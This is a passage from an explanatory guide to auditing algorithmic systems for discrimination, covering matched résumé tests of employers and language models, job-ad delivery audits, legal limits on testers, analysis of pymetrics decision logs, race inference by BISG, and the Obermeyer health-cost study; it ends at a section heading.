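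In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters tried to identify particular companies that discriminate. They sent 83,643 applications to 108 large firms between 2019 and 2021, choosing up to 125 entry-level jobs at each firm, each in a different county. Most jobs received eight applications, sent in pairs a day or two apart. Employers contacted 25.1 percent of white-named applicants and 23.0 percent of Black-named applicants within 30 days. Adjusting for other details of the applications left a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

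Firms varied widely around that average. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that limits the expected share of false accusations to 5 percent. Some firms favoured men and others favoured women, so an audit that pooled all the firms would have found almost no gap between the sexes.

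These studies tested whole decision systems, including any software and the recruiters who used it. Kline and colleagues found that the gaps varied little across the outside companies that ran the firms' hiring websites, and inferred that screening algorithms probably did not explain why some firms discriminated more than others. Their experiment could not show which person or program had made any one decision.

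### Language models that read résumés

Researchers have since applied the same method to large language models, which can be tested thousands of times for little money. These audits usually test a model using a prompt the researchers wrote, so they leave out the employer's own settings, thresholds and recruiters. Their results also differ on which groups the models favour.

*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the largest such tests. The researchers' summary for VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), describes about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned qualifications, which five models scored from 0 to 100. All five gave women higher scores than men, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men. With GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, Black women scored 0.38 points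 above white men and Black men 0.30 points below. Such small differences matter near a cut-off. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, a Black man's chance of advancing would be 1.4 percentage points lower than a white man's.

Gao and colleagues asked 14 models whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview, using 24,024 Black–white pairs per model. GPT-3.5 invited only the applicant with the white name in 953 pairs and only the applicant with the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, none significantly favoured white names and nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Two of those nine results would no longer be significant after a correction for testing 14 models. Most of the later models also favoured women.

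Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations of models, perhaps because developers changed the training that follows a model's initial learning from text. But their evidence for the older generation comes from a single model, which approved 91 percent of applicants. They also describe that model's racial gap as larger than the gap among human employers, which they put at 1.6 points, but it is about the same size as Kline and colleagues' headline figure of 2.1 points.

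A November 2026 study, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues), found a bias in favour of men in salary estimates by five models. The researchers made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups. Each model estimated a salary for every version twice, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was between 1.0 and 2.8 percent higher for men than for women in all ten combinations of model and role. Differences by race were less consistent.

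Besides changing the name, title and pronouns, Keita and colleagues described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic", because real résumés and references often differ in this way. They then tested the two kinds of change separately on 300 résumés, using four models. When the descriptions were identical, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three models in the recruiter role, but in only one in the expert role. Where this effect was statistically detectable, it explained between about a third and three fifths of the gap, and the descriptive wording explained the rest.

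These results conflict even for the same model. GPT-3.5 gave women higher scores in the study by An and colleagues, but favoured men by 1.9 percentage points in the yes-or-no test by Gao and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini answered yes for women more often in Gao and colleagues' test, but Keita and colleagues found that it estimated men's salaries $899 higher on average. The audits used different résumés, prompts, signals and outputs, so comparing them cannot show which of these differences caused the conflict. Still, a model could plausibly favour women for interviews and offer them less money, so an employer that uses it for both decisions would need to test both.

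Vohra and Ravikiran tried to isolate the effect of one of these choices, the format of the question. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In hiring, lending and medical triage, the models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four candidates. None of 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. Black-named applicants had an advantage of about 0.05 points in the ratings, which was not significant after the correction. The hiring data ruled out a ranking penalty of more than about 0.05 positions for Black-named candidates. Being listed first gained a candidate 0.11 positions, as much as any effect of race or sex they measured, so auditors who test rankings need to rotate the order of the candidates.

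The models also tied every set of candidates whose applications were identical except for the names. These ties may not show fairness, because the models tied candidates who differed only in a hobby too. When asked what such a request was for, they usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. An auditor who shows a model two such résumés side by side may therefore learn only that the model can detect the match. For this reason, Vohra and Ravikiran drew their conclusions about ranking from sets of candidates with different qualifications, balanced so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality.

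The null result does not show that these models are unbiased in every use. The prompts were short, and *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that realistic details about the employer could produce gaps of up to 12 percent in interview rates. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of 14.8 million prompts by Tonneau and colleagues, in which using different signals of the same group changed both the size and the direction of the measured bias.

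A gap of zero can also hide many changed decisions, which still harm the applicants rejected because of their names. In the data from Gao and colleagues, the OpenAI model GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in 2,803 pairs, almost 12 percent of the total, but the differences favored each of the two groups almost equally often. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found a similar pattern when models scored candidates from a one-sentence evaluation written by another model. No group did consistently better, but changing the name still raised or lowered individual scores.

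### Who sees a job advertisement

An advertising platform decides who learns about a job. In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2015), Datta, Tschantz and Datta ran 1,000 automated browsers and set the user's sex in Google's advertising settings to male for a random half and female for the rest. All the browsers visited the same job-related websites and then collected the advertisements on a news site. Google showed an advertisement for coaching towards jobs paying over $200,000 to the male group 1,852 times and to the female group 318 times.

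Random assignment means the sex setting caused the difference, but the experiment could not show who was responsible. The coaching company might have aimed its advertisement at men, other advertisers might have outbid it for ad space shown to women, or Google's software might have predicted that men were more likely to click.

Later researchers ruled out the first of these explanations by buying the advertisements themselves. Such a test reverses the usual design, because the auditor varies the advertisement and observes who the platform shows it to. For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues ran advertisements on Facebook with the same target audience, budget and timing, so targeting could not explain any difference in who saw them. In the most extreme cases, Facebook delivered advertisements for lumber jobs to an audience that was 90 percent male and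 72 percent white, and advertisements for supermarket cashiers to one that was 85 percent female.

The researchers also checked whether users' reactions had caused the skew. They made some images almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank square while software could still read the picture. Facebook delivered these advertisements to different groups in much the same way as the visible versions. Users could not have been reacting to pictures they could not see, so Facebook's automated analysis of the images must have influenced who received the advertisements.

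Men and women might differ in their qualifications for some jobs, such as lumber and supermarket work, and US law may allow a platform to take qualifications into account. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann therefore compared jobs that required similar qualifications but whose existing workforces differed. For example, Domino's and Instacart both needed delivery drivers, but most Domino's drivers were men, while Instacart had a larger share of women. The researchers advertised each pair of jobs to the same audience at the same time, so that competing advertisers and the mix of people online would affect both alike. On Facebook, men made up a larger share of the people shown the Domino's advertisement than of those shown the Instacart one, and there were similar skews for software engineering and sales jobs. The researchers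 found no such skew on LinkedIn.

The test compares the two advertisements because even a neutral platform might reach more women than men at a particular hour. If 5,000 people see each advertisement, and women make up 48 percent of one audience and 54 percent of the other, the difference is 6 percentage points and the z-statistic is about 6. With this design, auditors can attribute the difference to delivery, but they cannot tell whether the platform's software relied on past clicks, the employer's image or something else.

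The older of these studies are weak evidence about how Facebook now delivers housing, job and credit advertisements in the United States, because the company has since changed how it handles them. In 2019 it agreed, in settlements with civil rights groups, to stop advertisers from targeting these advertisements by age or sex. Those restrictions did not address how Facebook itself selected who saw an advertisement from within the audience the advertiser had chosen. In 2022 its parent company, Meta, settled a housing discrimination case with the US Justice Department and agreed to build a system that compares the people who have seen an advertisement with the eligible audience and adjusts delivery to narrow the difference. Meta introduced the system for housing in 2023 and said it would extend it to jobs and credit.

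In 2024 Imana, Korolova and Heidemann reported that Meta delivered for-profit colleges' advertisements to a larger share of Black users than it did comparable advertisements for public universities. In 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had discriminated by sex in showing job advertisements to Dutch users. Campaigners had run tests in which an advertisement for a receptionist went almost entirely to women.

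### Do names signal race or social class?

An employer who rejects an applicant named Lakisha may be reacting to the poverty he associates with the name rather than to her race. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this using the education of mothers who had given their babies each name. If employers were responding to class, applicants whose names were associated with better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks within each racial group. They found no such pattern, and a better address did not help applicants with Black names more than those with white names. The comparison of names was a weak check, though, because each male name appeared on only about 70 résumés.

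Kline and colleagues had much more data and could not detect any difference in contact rates between first names within the same race and sex. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), which used 76 first names, estimated that race and sex explained nearly all of the variation in contact rates between names. Neither result rules out that employers associate every distinctively Black name with a lower class. But an employer who rejects Black applicants because it assumes they are poor is still treating them differently because of race.

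Results for one set of names may not apply to another group or to software. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, warns that its Hispanic names do not isolate race. An auditor can reduce the problem by using many names, reporting whether a few of them account for the result, and repeating the test with another signal, such as membership in a professional association.

### The Heckman–Siegelman critique

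James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a more technical objection in 1993. Matched résumés can have the same average implications for two groups while leaving different amounts of uncertainty about each. Suppose an employer needs staff with an ability of at least 70 on some scale, and a résumé implies an average of 60 whichever group the applicant belongs to. Individual ability varies around that average with a standard deviation of 10 in group A and 5 in group B. The chance of meeting the requirement is:

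Φ((average − 70) ÷ standard deviation)

Here Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. The chance is 16 percent for the applicant from group A and 2 percent for the applicant from group B, so an employer who judges by these chances will seem biased against B. If the auditor instead sends résumés that imply an average of 80, the chances are 84 and 98 percent, and the same employer will seem biased against A. Which group the employer seems to discriminate against depends on the quality of the résumés, even though the groups have the same average ability.

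*Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) shows how to correct for this if the test cases vary in qualifications that affect hiring. In the example, raising the average from 60 to 80 moves group A by two standard deviations and group B by four, so the employer responds more strongly to qualifications in group B. From this, the auditor can infer that group B's spread is half as large as group A's. Allowing for that difference removes the apparent discrimination. The correction assumes that a given qualification improves performance equally in both groups, which the auditor may be unable to check.

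The critique matters most to economists who want to measure prejudice. US law generally prohibits an employer from using race to estimate an applicant's ability, even if the estimate is accurate, so the behaviour in the example would still be disparate treatment. An auditor should include weak, borderline and strong cases, because testing only one level could miss the bias or get its direction wrong.

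### Can an auditor vary race alone?

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann rejects the premise that an auditor can change a person's race while leaving everything else about them unchanged. She argues that race consists partly of the social relations and meanings that matched tests try to hold constant, such as where people live, which schools they attend and how others interpret their behaviour. By her account, putting a Black-sounding name on a white applicant's résumé does not simply change the applicant's race. Auditors already need a view about what race is and which kinds of treatment are wrong to decide which details to match.

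Defenders of matched tests can reply that they only need to show that changing a name changes the decision. That is useful evidence of disparate treatment even if nobody can define the effect of race as a whole. But Kohler-Hausmann's argument does limit how an auditor should describe the result. The auditor can report that the program accepted fewer applications with these Black-sounding names, but saying that race reduced the chance of acceptance by 3.5 points would claim more than the experiment measured.

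The result also depends on which details differ between the matched cases. Keita and colleagues found a larger gap when they varied descriptive wording as well as names, because the wording accounted for part of the disadvantage. Varying more details makes the cases more like the people they represent, but makes it harder to tell which detail caused the result.

### Why a matched test can miss disparate impact

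Matching holds constant the proxies through which a neutral rule disadvantages a group. A program that rejects applicants with long employment gaps would therefore pass a matched test that varies only the names, because both applicants in each pair would have the same gaps.

Something similar happens when an auditor tries to correct real decisions. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) changed the protected attributes in people's records to those of the advantaged group, rescored the records and corrected the decisions that came out differently. This substantially raised the disadvantaged group's impact ratio but did not make selection rates equal, because inputs that Barach had classed as merit still carried information about the protected attributes. Some systems have no obvious demographic signal for the auditor to change. The pymetrics games,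 for example, contained no overt demographic information, yet Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact in the games' results.

An auditor who suspects a particular proxy can vary it in the test cases. Pairs that differ only in the length of the employment gap would reveal that program's rule. To estimate how much the rule disadvantages women, she would also need data from real applicants showing what share of women and what share of men have long gaps. She also has to guess which proxy to test.

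### What the law allows outside testers to do

When Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed auditing platforms in 2014, they feared that using invented accounts might be a crime. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access, and many websites' terms of service forbid false profiles. Sandvig and other researchers sued to challenge the law because they wanted to test job websites for discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington, DC, ruled that violating a consumer website's terms of service is not by itself a crime under the act, and dismissed the case as moot because the planned research was not criminal. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling.

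The Supreme Court also read the act narrowly a year later. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), it held that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his purpose. The Court left open whether a website's written terms alone can place information off limits. In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy against prosecuting people merely for breaking terms of service, and gave fictional accounts on hiring, housing and rental websites as an example. The policy could change, but the criminal risk is much lower than it appeared in 2014 for testers who do not bypass passwords or other technical barriers.

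A company can still sue for breach of contract or close a tester's accounts. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, a federal appeals court held in 2022 that collecting public profiles probably did not violate the computer crime law. Later that year, the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping data and using fake accounts. Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University researchers in 2021 after they collected political advertisements through volunteers' browsers. An auditor should get permission if she can do so without alerting the company to the test cases. Otherwise, she should get legal advice before creating any accounts.

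Permission to run a test does not guarantee the right to sue over its results. The Supreme Court has recognised testers' claims under fair housing law, but Kline and colleagues say it is unresolved whether organisations that test employers can sue. In 2024 the Court made it harder for organisations to sue on the ground that they had spent money opposing a practice. The EEOC can file its own charge without a complaint from a rejected applicant, and it filed an average of 13 a year between 2016 and 2019. A private auditor's evidence may therefore be most useful to a regulator, or to real applicants who can show that the system rejected them.

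Ethical rules also constrain testers. Sandvig and colleagues point out that audits deceive people and waste their time without their consent, and that only questions of great importance justify this. In 2001 a Columbia University professor sent New York restaurants false complaints of food poisoning to study customer service, and about two dozen owners sued. Testing software directly avoids most of this deception and wasted time. But if the software passes only the top 50 candidates to a recruiter, a convincing fictitious applicant can take a real person's place, so the auditor should withdraw her test cases as soon as she has recorded the result.

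## Analysing records of real decisions

An auditor needs a log of a system's past decisions to learn how many real people it has turned away. Unlike testing with invented applicants, analysing a log deceives nobody and takes no real applicant's place. However, someone has to give the auditor the log, and she cannot control who is in it.

### From the log to a comparison

Bommasani and colleagues used such a log to study pymetrics' game-based hiring software. The log covers 4,197,168 applications from December 2018 to December 2022. Their study illustrates most of the six steps in an audit of this kind.

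1. Obtain the log. Each row should describe one decision, with the date, the job, an identifier for the person, the model that scored them, the score and the outcome. The pymetrics log had all of these except the employer's final decision.
2. Clean the log and write down every deletion. Bommasani and colleagues removed models that had scored only test cases, applications without a score, and near-identical duplicates. They also separated employers that shared an identification number by mistake.
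3. Attach the protected attributes. People's own answers are the best source. Pymetrics asked applicants for their race and sex, but only if the employer allowed it.
4. Choose the unit of analysis, meaning which decisions to count together. The unit could be everything a vendor handled, one employer's applications or the applications for a single position.
5. Compare the groups within each unit, using the measure chosen in advance.
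6. Check the *target*, which is the outcome the developers trained the system to predict, against independent evidence.

To build a model for a client, pymetrics took the game results of at least 50 people already doing the job and trained the model to tell them apart from random players in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and Bommasani and colleagues counted everyone above 0.5 as recommended. They treated the rest as rejected, because a position drew 2,404 applications on average and recruiters could not have read them all.

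### What the pymetrics records showed

The pooled impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, but 82 of the 772 positions with enough Black applicants to test (10.62 percent) showed adverse impact on them even after correction for multiple tests.

Black applicants submitted 39,986 applications to those 82 positions, which is 25.87 percent of all the applications they made. Some press accounts have misreported this as a share of applicants. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one of the 82 positions is higher, at 30.70 percent.

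If the software had recommended Black applicants in these positions at the same rate as the most selected group in each position, it would have recommended 11,513 more of their applications. Dividing that by 39,986 gives an average gap of 29 percentage points, compared with a pooled gap of less than six. Fewer than a quarter of the positions accounted for 80 percent of the affected applications, so a regulator with the same records could start with about 20 positions.

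The method of comparison cannot by itself explain the adverse impact found in 82 of 772 positions. Bommasani and colleagues compared every group with whichever group did best in that position, and the best of several rates will be high partly by luck. But white applicants went through the same calculation, and only 4 of 877 positions showed adverse impact on them.

The results for women depended heavily on which groups were compared. The software recommended men and women at nearly the same rate, and only 1.75 percent of positions showed adverse impact on women. But when Bommasani and colleagues divided applicants by both race and sex, 43.84 percent of Black women's applications went to positions that showed adverse impact on Black women. Part of that increase arises because each group is compared with the most recommended of a larger number of groups, so the figure is not directly comparable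 with the 25.87 percent for Black applicants as a whole.

### How pooling hides a gap, or creates one

Pooling can hide a gap completely if the disadvantages run in opposite directions.

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 50 of 100 (50%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 0.71 |
| Second job | 70 of 100 (70%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0.71 |
| Both jobs pooled | 120 of 200 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 1.0 |

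The software fails the four-fifths rule for each job, with a z-statistic of 2.9, yet the pooled figures are equal. Its preference for Black applicants in the first job does not help a Black applicant who wanted the second. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of software that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, which could also appear to treat men and women equally overall.

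Pooling jobs can also produce a gap in selection rates that does not exist within any single job. Suppose the software selects 80 percent of both male and female applicants for one job and 20 percent of both for another. If 80 of 100 men but only 20 of 100 women apply for the first job and the rest apply for the second, the pooled selection rates are 68 percent for men and 32 percent for women, a ratio of 0.47. An auditor who reported only that ratio would blame the software for a gap caused by applicants' choices. She should still ask why so few women applied for the first job, but she would need evidence beyond the software's log to find out.

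Grouping similar jobs still hides most of the gaps. When Bommasani and colleagues sorted the positions by occupation, only architecture and engineering had an overall ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants, and it contained just eight testable positions. In computer and mathematical jobs the overall ratio was 0.81, yet one position in six showed adverse impact. Averaging the ratios of individual positions can also hide them. The average for Black applicants was 0.84, which is above the 0.8 threshold.

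Some pooling is defensible, because positions with few applicants yield unreliable numbers. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) reprints the text of the US guidelines, which make an exception for small numbers. But that exception covers evidence from elsewhere only if the procedure was used there "in the same manner in similar circumstances". Different pymetrics models trained on different employers' staff do not obviously meet that condition. Positions that shared a model might, and 42 of the models served more than one employer. So an auditor short of data could reasonably combine positions that used the same model and the same cut-off. The official guidance on New York City's audit law seems to go much further, merging a vendor's data across positions and employers.

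### Following the same person across jobs

An auditor can also analyse each applicant's outcomes across all their applications. Because each person in the pymetrics log had a permanent identifier, Bommasani and colleagues could count how many people the software rejected everywhere they applied. Among those who applied to four positions, it rejected 10 percent from all four. If it had made each decision independently at the average rejection rate of 41.8 percent, it would have rejected only about 3 percent from all four (0.418⁴).

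They ran the same calculation on the fictitious applications that Kline and colleagues had sent to 108 large companies, where many recruiters and different software made the decisions. The number of these applicants whom every employer rejected was about what independent decisions would produce. The comparison suggests that when employers rely on one vendor, some people get the same answer repeatedly. An applicant's game results stayed on file for 330 days, so a second application within that time used largely the same data.

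The evidence is thinner for people who applied widely. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4 percent of them, about 20 people, got no recommendation. Repeated rejection also does not prove that the software was wrong, because some applicants may have suited none of the jobs they chose. To examine this, Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics score 939 applicants on 495 models, most of which had never been used to assess them. Every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models. A matched test with human recruiters could not have shown this, because nobody can ask a recruiter to reconsider the same person for hundreds of past vacancies.

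### The audit that pymetrics passed

Pymetrics passed an outside audit of its software, which four researchers at Northeastern University carried out in the summer of 2020. They published the results in 2021 with four of the company's employees. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes an unusually open arrangement. Pymetrics funded the work through a grant to the university, paid in full before the company saw the findings. The researchers kept the right to publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem.

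The researchers received the working files for seven completed models, but the data behind only one. Pymetrics had checked each model on a reference group, typically of more than 10,000 past players with equal numbers from each racial group, and promised not to release any model with an impact ratio below 0.8. Two data scientists also had to review each model using a checklist of more than 100 questions. The researchers confirmed that the code calculated the ratio correctly and did not use race or sex as an input. They then tried to get a biased model past the ratio check by supplying manipulated training data, as a dishonest client might, but failed.

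*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents the 2021 audit of pymetrics as an example of accountable AI done well, and the audit did check carefully whether pymetrics followed its own procedure. But the researchers and the company had agreed beforehand not to examine the choice of fairness measure, combinations of race and sex, or the tests that pymetrics ran on models already in use. In a white paper on removing bias, pymetrics (2023) compared an AI audit to the safety tests of a new car before someone drives it. The 2021 audit was similarly limited to checks made before a model was used.

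The audit and the 2026 study are consistent. A model can treat a balanced reference group evenly and still disadvantage Black applicants for a particular job, who may play the games differently from the reference group. Wilson and colleagues warned that the bias checks might be flawed if the reference group did not represent real applicants, but they were reassured by the company's statement that it retested models after release and withdrew any that failed. The 2026 results cast doubt on that reassurance, but they do not prove that the retesting failed, because Bommasani and colleagues combined up to four years of applications for a position, and pymetrics could have replaced some of the models during that time.

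### What the pymetrics log leaves out

The most serious gap in the 2026 study is missing data on race. Pymetrics had told the 2021 auditors that over 75 percent of players completed its demographic survey, but in the later records about 60 percent of applicants had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated the total harm, because they could not count affected applicants who did not give their race, or positions where fewer than 30 applicants did.

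That is probably right for the number of people affected, but the ratios could be wrong in either direction. Suppose that 1,000 Black people apply for a position and 400 of them report their race. The software recommends 180 of the 400, or 45 percent, and 60 percent of white applicants, so the ratio is 0.75. If it also recommended 360 of the 600 who did not report their race, the true rate for Black applicants would be 54 percent and the ratio 0.90. An auditor can look for a warning sign by comparing the selection rate of all applicants who reported a race with that of all who did not. Similar rates would be mildly reassuring, though they could still hide differences within each race.

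Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62 percent of the 772 positions they could test. They excluded the other 974 positions because they were too small, and the data do not show whether adverse impact was more or less common there. If none of those positions had adverse impact, the share across all positions would be 4.7 percent.

Employers also used the scores differently. Some divided the recommended applicants into two levels, and others sorted all applicants into five bands. Bommasani and colleagues argue that this hardly matters because they studied rejections, and an applicant who scored below 0.5 was unlikely to get further. But an employer that interviewed only the top band was in effect using a much higher cut-off, where the impact ratio could be lower or higher than at 0.5. Without the employers' final decisions, the study measures only the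 software's recommendations, not the whole decision system.

The study applies a US standard and US racial categories to many applicants whom US law may not cover. The US was the most common recorded country but accounted for only 16 percent of applicants, and more than half had no recorded country. The results also come from a single vendor, whose games work differently from software that reads résumés.

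### Inferring race from names and addresses

When nobody has recorded race, auditors in the United States often estimate it. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines two kinds of census data: how common a surname is within each racial group, and what share of a neighbourhood's residents belong to each group. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) sets out the calculation. For each race, the auditor multiplies two probabilities:

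P(surname | race) × P(race | neighbourhood)

She then divides each result by the total for all races, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose that a neighbourhood is 60 percent white and 40 percent Black, and that 1 in 1,000 white people and 4 in 1,000 Black people have a certain surname. The products are 0.0006 and 0.0016, so a resident with that surname has a 73 percent chance of being Black.

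The calculation assumes that once someone's race is known, their address provides no further information about their surname. This assumption is doubtful for broad categories. Vietnamese and Indian families both count as Asian, for example, but they have different surnames and often live in different places. In *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, Greengard and Gelman (2023) improve the calculation by using voter lists, which show where particular surnames are common.

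The census data introduce further errors, because the census often undercounts minorities and its surname files omit many rare minority names. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* warns that these errors are strongly correlated with race, so they will not cancel out when groups are compared. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), which applies the method to LinkedIn members, also notes the criticism that the method's six categories are too broad to reveal some groups' disadvantages.

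Even an auditor who has correct probabilities for each applicant's race can reach a wrong answer about discrimination. For example, a lender might have 1,000 applicants from each of two neighbourhoods, one 80 percent white and 20 percent Black, and the other the reverse. The lender approves 70 percent of applicants from the first and 40 percent from the second. An auditor who knows only the addresses can assign each applicant the more likely race, or she can count each person as a fraction of each race, such as 0.8 white and 0.2 Black. The table compares the results of both methods with the truth in two situations.

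| White and Black approval rates | Lender treats neighbours alike | Lender favours white applicants within each neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| True rates | 64% and 46% | 72% and 38% |
| Estimate from the likelier race | 70% and 40% | 70% and 40% |
| Estimate from fractions | 64% and 46% | 64% and 46% |

In the last column, the lender approves 75 percent of white and 50 percent of Black applicants from the first neighbourhood, and 60 and 35 percent from the second. Total approvals in each neighbourhood are the same as before, so the auditor's estimates do not change. Counting people as fractions gives exactly the right answer when the lender treats neighbours alike, but here the lender discriminates between them, and the auditor reports a gap of 18 points when the true gap is 34.

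*Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) found in simulations that assigning people to a race by a probability cut-off exaggerated the gap between races when outcomes depended only on location. The exaggeration shrank as outcomes within each location differed more by race. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) states that, in general, the standard estimates are biased unless the outcome is independent of race once surname, address and the other recorded details are known. A system violates that condition if it treats two people differently by race when all those details are the same. These estimates are therefore least reliable for some of the discrimination an auditor most wants to find.

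An auditor who has to use BISG should keep the probabilities instead of assigning each person a single race. If she can obtain self-reported race for even a few hundred people, she can compare the estimated gap among them with the real one. She may not be able to use the method at all. The pymetrics log contained no names, and few countries outside the United States publish the necessary tables of surnames by race. *ℓBISG* (2026) replaces those tables with lists of names associated with each group, which could make estimates possible in more places, though neither version estimates age or disability.

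### Outcomes for the people turned away

A log usually records what happened afterwards only for the people the system selected, so an auditor cannot calculate most error rates directly. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem.

Suppose a lender approves 400 of its 1,000 Black applicants, and 320 of those approved repay. An auditor wants to know what share of the applicants who would have repaid were rejected. If none of the 600 rejected applicants would have repaid, the share is zero. If all of them would have, it is 600 ÷ (320 + 600), or 65 percent. The lender's records are consistent with every figure in between, and collecting more records of the same kind will not narrow the range.

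Approving a random sample of the people the system would reject reduces this uncertainty. If the lender approves 50 of the 600 at random and 20 of them repay, the auditor can estimate that about 240 of the 600 would have repaid. The system therefore rejects about 240 of an estimated 560 good borrowers, or 43 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 33 to 50 percent. The lender makes 30 bad loans in the experiment and has to repeat it for each group it wants to compare. A benefits office can check a random sample of claims that its software did not flag much more cheaply, but an employer would find it far harder to hire people at random.

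Comparing how well selected people do can wrongly suggest discrimination, because average outcomes can differ between groups even under a single standard. If the Black borrowers whom a lender approved repay more often than the white ones, the lender might seem to have held them to a higher standard. But suppose a lender approves everyone with at least a 50 percent chance of repaying. In one group, half of those approved have a 90 percent chance and half have a 60 percent chance, so 75 percent repay on average. In the other group, half have a 70 percent chance and half have a 60 percent chance, so 65 percent repay on average. The lender appears to have been easier on the second group, although it applied the same cut-off to both.

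Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good any applicant was. This weakens their findings about repeated rejection, because they cannot tell whether the repeatedly rejected applicants would have done the jobs well. It does not weaken their finding of adverse impact, which depends only on selection rates. The employers could still try to justify the gaps in those rates, but the log contains no evidence about whether they would succeed.

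### When the system predicts the wrong thing

The pymetrics models learned to identify people who resembled an employer's existing staff. Neither study of the company tested whether such people make the best future staff. Wilson and colleagues excluded this question from their audit because, as computer scientists, they did not consider themselves qualified to judge it. If an employer had overlooked good Black candidates in the past, those candidates would have been missing from the examples its model learned from.

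In health care, researchers were able to check a target against independent evidence. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied software that hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, US health systems applied such tools to about 200 million people a year. The researchers examined the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3 percent qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling anyone else above the 55th percentile.

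The software did not use race. It predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the following year, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs. In the top 5 percent of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who checked only calibration against the developer's target would have approved the software as fair.

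Obermeyer and colleagues also had the patients' diagnoses and test results, so they could compare the scores with actual health. At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse diabetes, kidney function and blood pressure than white patients with the same score. Those measurements matter because a count of diagnosed conditions may miss illness among people who see a doctor less often.

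The two results are consistent because, among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent $1,801 a year less on those who were Black. All the patients had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, transport problems, mistrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors could all contribute, but their data cannot separate these causes.

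To estimate the effect on who received help, the researchers simulated replacing the healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This is the study's best-known result, but it depends on the hospital being able to rank everyone by their actual number of conditions, which no prediction can do perfectly.

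A second experiment is a better guide to what a developer could achieve. The researchers trained three new models the same way, each on a different target, and looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3 percent.

| Target | Share of patients who were Black | Share of all costs covered | Share of all active chronic conditions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
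| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made predictions of spending less accurate, which would matter to a hospital whose main aim was to save money. The right target therefore depends on the programme's purpose, and an auditor should get the organisation to state that purpose before examining its data.

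The doctors who reviewed the scores did little to correct them. Of the patients who eventually joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. The figure would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Human review does not necessarily remove a bias in the software.

When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 of its own patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then tried a new target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. Some of that improvement was to be expected, because the teams judged the new version by a health measure much like the one they had added to its target.

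## How many cases a test needs

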